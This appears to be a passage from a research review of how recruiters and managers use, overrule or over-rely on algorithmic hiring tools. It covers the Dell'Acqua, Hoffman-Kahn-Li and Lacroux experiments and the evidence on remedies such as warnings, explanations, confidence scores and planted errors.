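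The agreement figures show roughly how the 11 points were lost. Out of every 100 recommendations from the better tool, recruiters overruled about 26. About 18 of those were right and 8 were wrong, so overruling the tool did more than twice as much harm as good. The recruiters also accepted about half of the tool's mistakes. The same people can therefore rely on a tool too much and too little within the same hour, as Peng and colleagues' online workers did, and here relying on it too little caused more errors.

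Recruiters with the perfect tool showed algorithm aversion even more clearly. They were told that its recommendations had been correct in more than 99% of cases, and a bonus depended on their accuracy. They still overruled it about 15% of the time, and each time they were wrong.

Collins's figures also undermine the model's central assumption that checking reveals the truth, because recruiters who read the applications without a tool were wrong 28% of the time. Suppose instead that checking still carries a penalty of 0.1 but replaces the tool's signal with the recruiter's own judgement, which is right 72% of the time for every kind of candidate. Checking is then worthwhile only when the tool's best guess has less than a 62% chance of being right. With these changes, the model predicts a combined accuracy of about 79% with the weaker tool and 87% with the better one, so the dip between them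 disappears.

A sensible recruiter who knows how accurate the tool is can always do at least as well as the tool by following it. The model therefore can't explain how recruiters with an 85% accurate tool reached only 74% accuracy, however poor their own judgement was. They must have overrated their own judgement or underrated the tool's, and in that case aversion makes decisions worse, contrary to what the model implies.

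Collins's conclusion applies to "simple prediction tasks like this", and this one suited the algorithms unusually well. Engineers had built them to predict the same test score that Dell'Acqua used as the right answer, from the same survey data. The recruiters worked from CVs with little detail and were told to ignore everything except maths. A hiring manager may know things about the job or the team that no algorithm has data on, although field evidence on managers who overruled a hiring test suggests such knowledge helps less than managers tend to think.

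### Doubts about the cause

Even the difference in time has more than one possible explanation. Collins compared the descriptions that recruiters read before starting. The better tool was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, with the vast majority of its recommendations correct (about 85%). The weaker one was described as having performed "well" and made "some" mistakes, with the large majority of its recommendations correct (about 75%). Recruiters may have responded to the wording rather than the percentages, which Collins suspects had no effect. If so, an employer could keep the better tool and describe it less favorably.

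The practice rounds probably didn't correct these impressions. In eight applications, the better tool would make one mistake on average and the weaker tool would make two, so a recruiter could hardly tell them apart.

The tools may also have differed in how easy their mistakes were to spot. Recruiters with the weaker tool agreed with it only 53% of the time. Two judges who are each right about 75% of the time must agree on at least half of all cases, and they agree on exactly half only if they never make the same mistake. So these recruiters must have rejected around 95% of the weaker tool's wrong recommendations, while recruiters with the better tool rejected about half of its wrong ones. The ten extra seconds may have made the first group unusually alert, or the weaker tool may have misjudged candidates whose applications any person could read correctly, while the better tool misjudged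 candidates who were hard for everyone. Comparing how recruiters without a tool judged those same candidates would help show which explanation is right.

Dell'Acqua also uses a method called instrumental variables to argue that following the better tool caused the lower accuracy. The method estimates the effect of something people choose to do by using a random event that changes how often they do it. Here, the choice is whether to follow the tool, and the random event is being given the better tool rather than the weaker one. The method works only if the random event affects accuracy just by changing how often recruiters follow the tool. That condition fails because the better tool also gave better recommendations.

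The estimates are weak in any case. The estimated effect of following the tool on correct decisions is −0.041 with a standard error of 0.078, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on the confidence-weighted score is −1.08 with a standard error of 0.59, significant only at the 10% level. Both estimates are essentially the accuracy gap between the two groups divided by the gap in how often they agreed with the tool, so they restate the earlier comparison.

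A second experiment could resolve most of this, for example by giving both tools the same description. Collins expects the extra time and effort to replicate, but not the difference in accuracy. After four years, the paper seems to have no journal version, revised draft or direct replication, and the HBS AI Institute's 2026 article cites the original working paper.

### People with a tool against the tool alone

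The loss of accuracy that Collins noticed is common in other fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second comparison is a little harsh on the combination, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck.

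The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. They suggest that people can tell when the AI is wrong only if they are good at the task themselves. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, at 72% against the tool's 85%, were in the group where the AI was better.

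Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern with more capable systems. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Results vary greatly between studies, so neither average can be used to predict the effect of a particular screening tool. But the averages show that an employer who only compares recruiters with and without a tool may report an improvement even if its recruiters do worse with the tool than the tool does alone.

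Pride may be one reason people overrule good advice. In the experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants replaced recommendations they knew were 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. The paper connects this to earlier findings that workers sometimes choose a harder task to show expertise or protect their self-image. Recruiters, whose job is to judge people, have an obvious motive to do the same.

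The closest later test of Dell'Acqua's main idea is a fact-checking study, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). It asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements were true. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could look things up. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate showed certainty than when it was 50%. Some of that difference may be because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people. A second experiment randomized whether participants saw the estimates, and seeing them reduced the various measures of effort by 9% to 11%.

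Better information did make people work less, as Dell'Acqua predicted, but the loss of effort was too small to cancel out the benefit. Accuracy rose from 68.9% without the AI's estimates to 72.3% with them, and Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that blurring the estimates to keep people alert would have helped. Their test isn't quite the same as his, because they varied how confident one AI was about each statement, while he varied the accuracy of the whole tool. But their test is much larger, and its results make it less likely that employers would gain by choosing a worse tool, though there may be other ways to keep reviewers attentive.

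Participants again did worse than the AI when it was confident and better when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the worse performance almost entirely to people's overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves, rather than to distrust of the AI. Accuracy rose most, to 74.9%, when the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest. Hiding the AI's estimates from those people made almost no difference (74.7%).

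That experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best division of work between people and the AI was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Fact-checkers can calculate this because they have thousands of statements with known answers, but employers don't know how the candidates they reject would have performed.

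## Managers who overruled a hiring test

Dell'Acqua's recruiters lost accuracy by overruling a good tool, but they had only thin CVs to go on. Someone who has interviewed the candidates may know things that a tool has missed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied such managers at 15 firms that bought a job test and let their staff overrule it. The managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner.

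### What the test did for the firms

The firms all hired for the same kind of simple service job, comparable to data entry, call-centre work or marking standardised tests. The median worker stayed 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training, so early departures were expensive.

The test was an online questionnaire that took 30 to 60 minutes and covered personality, cognitive and computer skills, and imagined situations at work. The vendor's algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red score, based on which answers had been linked to longer tenure and better performance among earlier workers. About 48% of applicants scored green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the colour but few of the answers behind it. Their firms encouraged them to consider the score but let them hire lower-scoring applicants. These managers worked in human resources and generally didn't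 supervise the people they chose, so they were closer to recruiters than to hiring managers.

The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so Hoffman and colleagues could check whether tenure (the time a worker stays in the job) rose at a location when the test was introduced, compared with locations where nothing had changed. In the September 2017 revision, the last before the journal version, people hired with the test stayed about 26% longer (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 43%).

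A lower figure of about 15% is also cited, from an earlier abstract by Li, Hoffman and Kahn that refers to completed tenure. It is compatible with the 26%, because the 2017 revision also gives about 14% for completed jobs. The 26% comes from a method that accounts for the fifth of workers who were still employed when the data ended.

The test opened by describing the job and asking applicants whether it would suit them. This could have put off people who would soon have quit, so some of the gain may not have come from managers' choices.

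### Counting exceptions

An exception occurs when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one goes unhired. The researchers grouped applicants into pools, each consisting of the people whom one manager was considering at one location in one month. For each pool they calculated an exception rate:

exception rate = [yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens not hired + yellows not hired)] / largest number possible in that pool

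Suppose 10 green, 6 yellow and 4 red applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires two greens, one yellow and one red. The manager passes over 8 greens to hire the yellow, and 8 greens and 5 yellows to hire the red, which makes 21 exceptions. The maximum is 64, reached by hiring all four reds over the other 16 applicants. The exception rate is therefore 21/64, or 33%, about what hiring at random would produce in this pool. Hiring three greens and one yellow would have given a rate of 7/64, or 11%.

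The average pool had 260 applicants and an exception rate of 22%. In most pools, managers made fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced. This shows that their choices tended to agree with the test, but not necessarily that the test influenced them.

### Private information or error

A manager may overrule the test because an interview revealed something useful, or because the manager likes people with the same hobbies. The firm sees the same exception either way. Hoffman and colleagues separated the two with a model in which a manager values a candidate at

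(1 − k)a + kb

Here a is the candidate's value to the firm, b is anything else that sways the manager, and k, between 0 and 1, is the weight the manager gives b. The manager also forms a private but imperfect impression of a, for example from the interview.

A manager with no bias (k = 0) overrules the test only when their own impression of the applicants leads them to think the lower-rated person would be better for the firm. Among such managers, those who make the most exceptions have the best private information, and their hires should last longest. Managers with a high k also make many exceptions, but their hires turn out worse. If tenure falls as exceptions rise, at least some managers must be acting on something other than good information. This counts as bias in the model, even when it is an honest mistake such as overconfidence about reading people in interviews.

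The researchers compared managers at the same location, and locations had nearly seven managers on average. They adjusted for the month, the type of job, local unemployment, the number of applicants, the share hired, and the shares who scored green and yellow. They also averaged each manager's exceptions over all of their applicant pools, typically about 18, so that one unusually weak group of green applicants would matter less.

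Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, or six days for the median worker. The confidence interval for this reduction runs from almost zero to roughly 10%. Tenure differed by about 15% between people hired by managers at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exception rates.

Locations that made more exceptions also gained less from the test. The estimates imply that tenure rose by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% where the rate was one standard deviation higher. (One sentence in the 2017 revision has this the wrong way round, but the table behind it is clear.)

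### How far the inference holds

Nobody assigned exceptions at random, so something else about the managers or their applicants could explain the pattern. The data also includes hires but not job offers, so a manager who offered the job to every green applicant, was turned down, and then hired a yellow would appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis on pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this should happen less often, and the result held.

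They also looked at greens and yellows whom a manager had passed over for a lower-rated applicant but hired in a later month. If managers had judged these exceptions well, the people hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than that applicant, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, which could be noise, so the evidence of bad judgement is much stronger for red hires than for yellow ones. Even the red comparison may overstate the test's accuracy a little, because it includes only passed-over applicants whom the manager eventually chose to hire.

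Some exceptions may also reflect the firm's own priorities. A manager at the vendor told the researchers that recruiters always have targets for filling places by a set date. A recruiter who needs 20 people by 1 March might reasonably take a yellow applicant who can start then over a green one who can't. In the model this counts as bias, although the firm set the target.

Tenure is also a narrow measure of a good hire, and it favors the test, which its vendor designed largely to reduce turnover. Managers might have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues had hourly output for about a quarter of the hires and found no sign of this trade-off. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who were very slightly slower, though the difference wasn't significant. The test helped firms hire people who stayed longer, but it had no significant effect on output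 either, and some people stay because they can't find a better job.

The researchers warn against applying the result to skilled work. The employees they studied worked alone on one repeated task, so a manager's sense of who would fit into a team had little value. That sense could be much more valuable when hiring for a job such as the wholesaler's supply-chain analyst.

The authors softened their conclusion between versions. The early abstract concluded that managers made exceptions to the test because they were biased and "not because they are better informed", and that firms could improve productivity by limiting managers' discretion. The published abstract concludes that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, "not only because they have superior private information". The softer version fits the evidence better, since some managers may have overruled the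 test wisely even though the average effect of overruling it was negative.

The National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the working paper, went further in its 2016 summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*. It said that relying on test scores is better than allowing managers discretion for identifying workers who will stay longer. But managers at all the firms kept some discretion, so the study compares managers who overruled the test often with those who overruled it less, and few managers came close to never overruling it.

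The study also can't detect automation bias, because a good applicant whom a manager rejected because of a red score has no tenure to measure. Hoffman and colleagues could therefore estimate the harm from wrongly overruling the test, but not from wrongly following it.

### Does discretion protect applicants?

Managers in this study hired 8% of reds and 18% of yellows, compared with 23% of greens. Each exception they made gave a lower-rated applicant a job that a higher-rated one could have had. People who want a human to have the final say are often thinking of applicants whom the software has wrongly marked down. Overruling the software helps those applicants only if managers can tell which scores are wrong, and the tenure results suggest that many couldn't. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an even less encouraging experiment by Sele and Chugunova, in which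 human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

Hoffman and colleagues had no data on race, sex or age, so they could not determine whether the exceptions were fair. The nearest evidence is from a 2008 study by David Autor and David Scarborough of a job test at an American retail chain. The test lengthened tenure without reducing the minority share of those hired. Store managers' judgement before the test had apparently been no more favourable to minority applicants than hiring with the test was.

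Discretion can also allow discrimination. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 American job adverts in 2016 and 2017, assigning names and qualifications at random. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below White men's in management jobs, where employers must rely more on subjective judgement, but only 1.7 points below in office and administrative jobs.

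Management jobs differ from office jobs in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that discretion caused the larger gap. The randomly assigned qualifications are better evidence. In jobs with little room for judgement, an internship involving sales and clients narrowed the gap between White men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and programming and data-analysis skills narrowed it by 3.7 points. Either was enough to close a gap of about two points, although the estimates are imprecise. In jobs with a lot of room for judgement, the same qualifications did not narrow the gap.

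Removing human judgement isn't a reliable remedy either. In *Designing Gender Equity*, Mocanu (2024) studied a reform that reduced discretion in Brazil's public-sector hiring. Limiting discretion within existing selection methods, or adding impartial ones, cut the gender gap in hiring by a third, but abolishing subjective methods such as interviews didn't help. Braun and colleagues assume in their model that objective criteria are equally precise for every group, but a screening algorithm may not meet that condition, as the biased rankings in Wilson and colleagues' study showed.

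So whether more human discretion protects applicants depends on what information the person has that the tool lacks, and on which of them is more biased.

### Recruiters who trusted the algorithm less and followed it anyway

Managers who overrule a tool may simply dislike taking advice from software. Recruiters tend to express this dislike, known as algorithm aversion, when researchers ask them. In *Recruiters prefer expert recommendations over digital hiring algorithm* (2020), 135 recruitment professionals made hypothetical hiring choices and gave more weight to a colleague's recommendation than to an algorithm's.

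Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, measured both trust and behaviour in 694 French professionals who screened applications as part of their work. About half had done so for three years or more. Each participant read an advert for a human-resources manager and two invented CVs. One fitted the advert exactly, and the other was weaker on experience, education, languages and managerial skills.

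Some participants got no advice. Others received a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm by an invented start-up called HR Predict. Participants then rated both CVs out of 10, chose the one they thought was better, and reported how much they trusted the advice. The table shows the share who chose the better CV. The two figures for correct advice are calculated from the paper's totals.

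| Advice | Chose the better CV |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Correct, from the human expert | 74% |
| Wrong, from the human expert | 60% |
| Correct, from the algorithm | 68% |
| Wrong, from the algorithm | 45% |

Participants trusted the algorithm less than the expert, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, including when the advice was wrong. Yet the algorithm's wrong advice clearly lowered their accuracy compared with no advice, while the expert's had no significant effect. When the algorithm recommended the wrong candidate, participants on average rated the weaker CV slightly above the better one. Correct advice from either source didn't significantly widen the gap between the two ratings.

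Unlike Wilson and colleagues' equally qualified candidates, these two differed in ways that participants could see, so following the wrong advice meant going against evidence in the CVs, which is close to the definition of automation bias. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux are more cautious about using that term, because 36% chose the weaker CV without any advice, and some of those who followed the algorithm may have assumed it had noticed something they had missed. Nobody had told them how accurate it was. Someone who is right only 64% of the time alone could reasonably defer to a tool they believe is better.

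The evidence that the algorithm influenced people more than the expert did is weaker. Participants were about 24 percentage points more likely to choose the better CV when the algorithm's advice was correct than when it was wrong, compared with 14 points for the expert's advice, but the two sources' effects on CV ratings didn't differ significantly. The expert's advice also consisted of excerpts from a phone conversation, while the algorithm's was a ranking based on how well each applicant matched the job description. Participants may have responded to the apparent precision of a matching rate rather than to the fact that an algorithm produced it.

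### Two advisers who disagreed

The researchers then gave people both kinds of advice at once. In Lacroux and Martin Lacroux (2023), in *Recruiters' Behaviors Faced with Dual (AI and human) Recommendations in Personnel Selection*, 746 professionals judged a pair of CVs like those in the earlier experiment. The results for each group appear in slides by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, *Comment l'intelligence artificielle transforme les pratiques de recrutement ?*

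| Advice | Chose the better CV |
|---|---|
| None | 64.6% |
| Both correct | 79.9% |
| Both wrong | 48.3% |
| Only the algorithm correct | 59.7% |
| Only the expert correct | 50.0% |

Participants in every group that received advice again reported more trust in the expert than in the algorithm. But when the algorithm was wrong, accuracy was barely higher with a correct expert (50.0%) than with a wrong one (48.3%). When the expert was wrong, a correct algorithm raised accuracy more, from 48.3% to 59.7%. Averaged over the four groups, a correct algorithm added about 21 percentage points to accuracy and a correct expert added about 11.

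Half of the participants sided with the algorithm when it was wrong and half with the expert who was right, which doesn't support the slides' conclusion that recruiters follow the algorithm more. The gap between 59.7% and 50.0% is better evidence that the algorithm had more influence, but with roughly 150 people per group it could still be chance. Chance is less likely given that the algorithm had more influence than the expert in both experiments, by about ten points each time.

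### Why distrust doesn't prevent reliance

The trust scores resolve part of the contradiction. Participants in the 2022 experiment who got correct advice from the algorithm rated their trust in it at about 6.6 out of 9. They trusted it less than the expert but hardly distrusted it. A recruiter who prefers a colleague's opinion can still use a ranking to choose between two plausible CVs when no colleague is around.

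Participants' stated trust in algorithms can also differ from their reliance on them because they consider different things in each case. When asked about trust, they think about algorithms in general, or about what a professional ought to think of them. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that some answers may have been insincere because AI in recruitment is a sensitive subject. Choosing between two CVs is a more immediate problem, which participants can resolve by following the recommendation. The researchers suspect that some people put in less effort, rather than more, when advisers conflict.

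Inexperience with such tools may have contributed. In the 2022 experiment, 63% of participants had never used one and only 5% used one regularly. Those who had used one trusted the algorithm's advice less. But recruiters with more general recruitment experience were, if anything, more likely to follow the wrong recommendation. Low trust didn't reliably protect these recruiters or Wilson and colleagues' lay participants. An employer that surveys its recruiters about the screening software will therefore learn little about how much the software influences them.

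The French professionals seem to have followed an algorithm too much, while many managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study followed a test too little. This may be because the managers usually had interviews, which tend to leave people with strong and often overconfident impressions of a candidate, whereas the French participants had two short CVs from people they would never meet. If so, recommendations have the most influence at the screening stage, where recruiters know the least about applicants and reject the most.

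## Attempts to make reviewers check the recommendation

If recommendations have the most influence at screening, employers most need recruiters to check them at that stage. Researchers have tried more direct remedies than an implicit association test or a less accurate tool, from a one-line warning to a second reviewer. In hiring experiments, none of these remedies clearly improved people's choices.

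### A warning and a reminder of responsibility

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people to act as recruiters using a dashboard that made mistakes. Nine in ten participants were full-time students, mostly of psychology. For each of two vacancies, head of marketing and manager of a psychosocial facility, they had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants.

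The dashboard's opening page rated all ten applicants. Participants could click on an applicant to see an overview of their background, then click further to see details of their education, abilities and personality, and finally a transcript of their chat with a chatbot. For each vacancy, the researchers made the dashboard overrate two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement and underrate one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only in the overview and detail pages.

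Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential. Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The researchers recorded time, clicks and pages opened at each layer, and treated low levels of checking as automation bias.

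The warning increased some kinds of checking. For the first vacancy, warned participants opened about 15 detail pages, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds on the chatbot transcripts, while the control group spent 15. But only 4 of the 18 measures differed significantly, and 3 of those were about the transcripts, where the planted errors couldn't be found. The reminder of responsibility changed none of the measures, although people who read it reported feeling more responsible.

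Neither instruction improved the choices. The warned group averaged 4.39 correct picks out of five for each vacancy, while the control group averaged 4.10 and 4.46. Scores that high leave little room for improvement, and a sample of 93 could easily miss a small effect. Warned participants nevertheless rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 against 3.72. Half of the rating questions asked how thoroughly they had checked, so the rating partly reflects effort. Recruiters given such a warning might well report that it helped, even if their choices were no better.

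People who opened more overview and detail pages chose better, but this may be because careful people both check more and judge better. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) analysed what appears to be the same experiment in *The application of AI in digital HRM*. In 31 of the 186 selections, the participant opened no applicant's details, and all 31 contained an error. For the first vacancy, 36 participants looked most often at the applicant ranked first. Malin and colleagues therefore recommend unranked lists, but every participant saw a ranking, so the experiment can't show whether removing it would help.

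### Deciding first and seeing the advice second

Recruiters who see the ranking first may read the CVs looking for reasons to agree with it, while those who have already made a choice can compare the ranking with that choice. Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, tested the effect of this order with 122 people, most of them students. In each of five rounds, participants could listen to one-minute recorded introductions from six applicants for a sales job, and then hired one. Some saw an automated ranking before they listened, some saw it after a provisional choice, and the rest never saw one.

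Seeing the ranking second made people more satisfied with their decisions and more confident in their ability to select staff, but it had no significant effect on accuracy or time. Over the first three rounds, participants chose one of the two best applicants 84% of the time when the ranking came second, 83% when it came first and 79% without it. In later rounds, nearly everyone chose well.

The ranking was always right, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first protects people from a bad ranking. But deciding first may also make people stick with a worse choice when the ranking is right. The ranking matched 84% of provisional choices, and about 89% of final choices were of a top applicant. If nobody abandoned a good choice, people who had started with a worse one switched to a top applicant only about a third of the time.

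In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same figure in ten datasets on tasks outside hiring, such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people's first answer, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when that answer was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. People who had already given an answer resisted bad advice well, but largely because they resisted advice in general.

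Berger and colleagues propose that one person judge each case without seeing the AI's advice, and that a second person decide when the first person and the AI disagree. In simulations that recombined existing judgements, this method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than giving people the advice. It did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake.

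The AI and the first person disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in about 21 of these and wrong in 13. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of the cases where it was wrong, and so got about 21 of the 34 right. Always siding with the AI would also have got 21 right. On these averages, an employer who pays a second person to settle disagreements gets a human decision in each one, but no more accuracy than the tool alone.

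Some interfaces force people to think before they can accept advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that in one-off decisions these designs have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, but that three of them failed in an experiment on psychiatric risk assessment. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating. That could be a problem in hiring, where a recruiter might see the same prompt 400 times in a day.

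### Explanations

An explanation is meant to help reviewers notice when a tool's recommendation is based on a bad reason. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, as part of five experiments with 1,403 students and human-resources staff. Each participant judged whether 16 CVs met the criteria for a head of quality management at a car company. Half of the CVs met the criteria, and the advice was right 75% of the time.

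In three of the experiments, some participants also saw an explanation, either a heatmap that shaded the words the AI had treated as important or a set of bars showing how fully the applicant met each criterion. The bars should have made some errors obvious, for example when every bar was green but the AI called the applicant unsuitable. The table shows the share of correct decisions, and its last column combines explained and unexplained advice.

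| Explanation tested | No advice | Advice without explanation | Advice with explanation | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 61.1% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 62.1% |
| Bars | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 63.0% |

Explanations raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and people given wrong advice still scored about ten points lower than people given no advice. The bars made people more confident when the AI was wrong, but not more accurate. People in every group would have scored slightly higher, at 75%, if they had always copied the advice.

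Results from students may not apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. But in one of Cecil and colleagues' experiments, which gave no explanations for the advice, 242 human-resources employees did no better than students. Wrong advice cut the employees' accuracy from 68% to 56%.

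Explanations may fail because checking them is too much work. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. A recruiter who sees a bar showing 100% for leadership experience still has to read the CV to check it. A link to the relevant line might save them that work, though Cecil and colleagues didn't test one.

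### Confidence scores and error rates

A tool can also show how likely it is to be right. *Show me the evidence* (2026) lists this among the main approaches to reducing overreliance. But an overall error rate is little help in deciding which recommendations to check. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how accurate their better tool was, but most of the recommendations they overruled were correct.

A confidence score for each applicant may be more useful. Suppose a tool makes 60 mistakes in 400 applications. It assigns 95% confidence to 300 of its recommendations and 55% to the other 100, and both figures are accurate. The first group then contains 15 mistakes and the second contains 45. A recruiter with 400 minutes could spend four minutes on each application in the second group, which would cover three-quarters of the mistakes but leave the other 15 unchecked.

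The best evidence for this division of labour is Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, where accuracy was highest when the AI handled the statements it was confident about. Cecil and colleagues suggest a similar approach for hiring, showing advice only when the AI's confidence is above a certain level, but they didn't test it. An employer would also struggle to check whether the scores of the applicants it rejects are accurate.

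### Planted mistakes

When a tool is usually right, recruiters get little practice at catching its errors. Kupfer and colleagues propose planting errors and pointing them out when recruiters miss them. Airports do this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. As support, Kupfer and colleagues cite older studies of process control, in which operators who experienced failures during training relied on the system less afterwards. No hiring experiment seems to have tested the idea, but the training that some laws require for reviewers could include planted errors.

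Planted mistakes also let the employer measure how often recruiters catch errors, which ordinary logs can't show, because the employer knows the right answers. The estimate for any one recruiter is rough. Someone who catches 12 of 20 has a catch rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The employer also needs to record how often the same recruiter overrules correct recommendations, since a person who rejects every recommendation would catch all 20 mistakes. And it must use invented applicants, or correct the errors before a real applicant loses an interview because of them.

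Malin and colleagues suggest regularly switching the recommendations off so that recruiters have to judge applicants for themselves. An employer that chose at random which applicants to show without a recommendation could also estimate the tool's influence on recruiters' decisions.

### Accountability, and why more disagreement can mean less accuracy

People who must answer for a decision should take more care over it. Kupfer and colleagues cite flight simulations in which accountability reduced automation bias. They suggest their own reminder may have failed because accountability works when people answer for how they decided rather than for the result. This explanation is weak because they had told participants to expect questions about their reasoning.

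*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which is not about hiring, found that higher stakes slightly reduced the harm from AI advice. In an experiment with 876 people, the advice lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points when nothing was at stake and by about 13 points when there were stakes.

Accountability can also make people too reluctant to follow AI recommendations. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who got a better-paid second job. Some freelancers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had changed their answer to match the AI's. The second group changed their answers less often (26.2% of the time against 30.5%) and were less accurate (76.4% against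 79.1%). They were no better at telling when the AI was wrong.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the use of that ability appropriate reliance. Suppose a tool makes yes-or-no recommendations on 400 applications and gets 340 right. Each wrong recommendation a reviewer overrules adds one correct decision to that total, and each right one they overrule subtracts one.

| Recruiter | Right recommendations overruled | Wrong recommendations overruled | Correct decisions |
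|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 17 of 340 | 18 of 60 | 341 |
| More sceptical of everything | 51 of 340 | 27 of 60 | 316 |
| Better at spotting mistakes | 17 of 340 | 27 of 60 | 350 |

The sceptical recruiter overrules the tool more than twice as often as before and catches 50% more mistakes, yet makes 25 fewer correct decisions. With a tool this accurate, overruling increases the number of correct decisions only if the recruiter is at least 5.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 340 to 60. An employer that treats frequent disagreement as proof of careful review may therefore reward the recruiter who makes fewer correct decisions.

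### The cost in time

Reviewing 400 applications at one minute each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. The table shows estimates of the time each remedy would add. The disagreement rates come from Berger and colleagues, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Remedy | Assumption | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first, then see the advice | 30 seconds to reconsider a third of applications | 1 h 7 min |
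| Second person for disagreements | 1 minute each for 22–49% of applications | 1 h 28 min to 3 h 16 min |
| Explanations | 15 seconds per application | 1 h 40 min |
| Confidence scores | 3 seconds per application | 20 min |
| Planted mistakes | 20 extra applications | 20 min |
| Accountability through written reasons | 30 seconds per application | 3 h 20 min |
| More time to read | 3 minutes per application instead of 1 | 13 h 20 min |

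If the employer doesn't provide the extra hours, recruiters have less time to read CVs. A recruiter who has to write a reason for every decision within the original 6 hours and 40 minutes has 30 seconds left to read each CV. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) makes the general point that human review is "not a cost-free oracle".

Giving reviewers more time is the most expensive remedy and may achieve little by itself. When Cecil and colleagues removed the 60-second limit, students given wrong advice were 62% accurate, compared with 61% in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different students, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that time pressure was the main problem.

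*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes a less demanding compromise for academic hiring, in which software only sets the order of reading and the committee still reads every file. Promising applicants get attention before the readers tire. But the readers are tired by the time they reach the bottom of the list, where they need to notice any applicant the software ranked too low.

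## How recruiters use screening tools in practice

In the experiments, researchers decided what people saw and made sure they were shown the tool's advice. Recruiters at work can often ignore a tool, search for candidates without it, or let it run a whole stage of hiring unsupervised. Studies of real hiring capture more of this behaviour, but they lack much of the control that made the experiments easy to interpret.

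### A retailer whose managers chose from an algorithm's list

Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), in *After the algorithms*, studied one of Sweden's largest food retailers as it moved from traditional to algorithmic recruitment. They used the company's employment records and job applications to compare the results of the two processes. The company already had a diverse workforce and hoped the new process would make it more diverse, but diversity fell.

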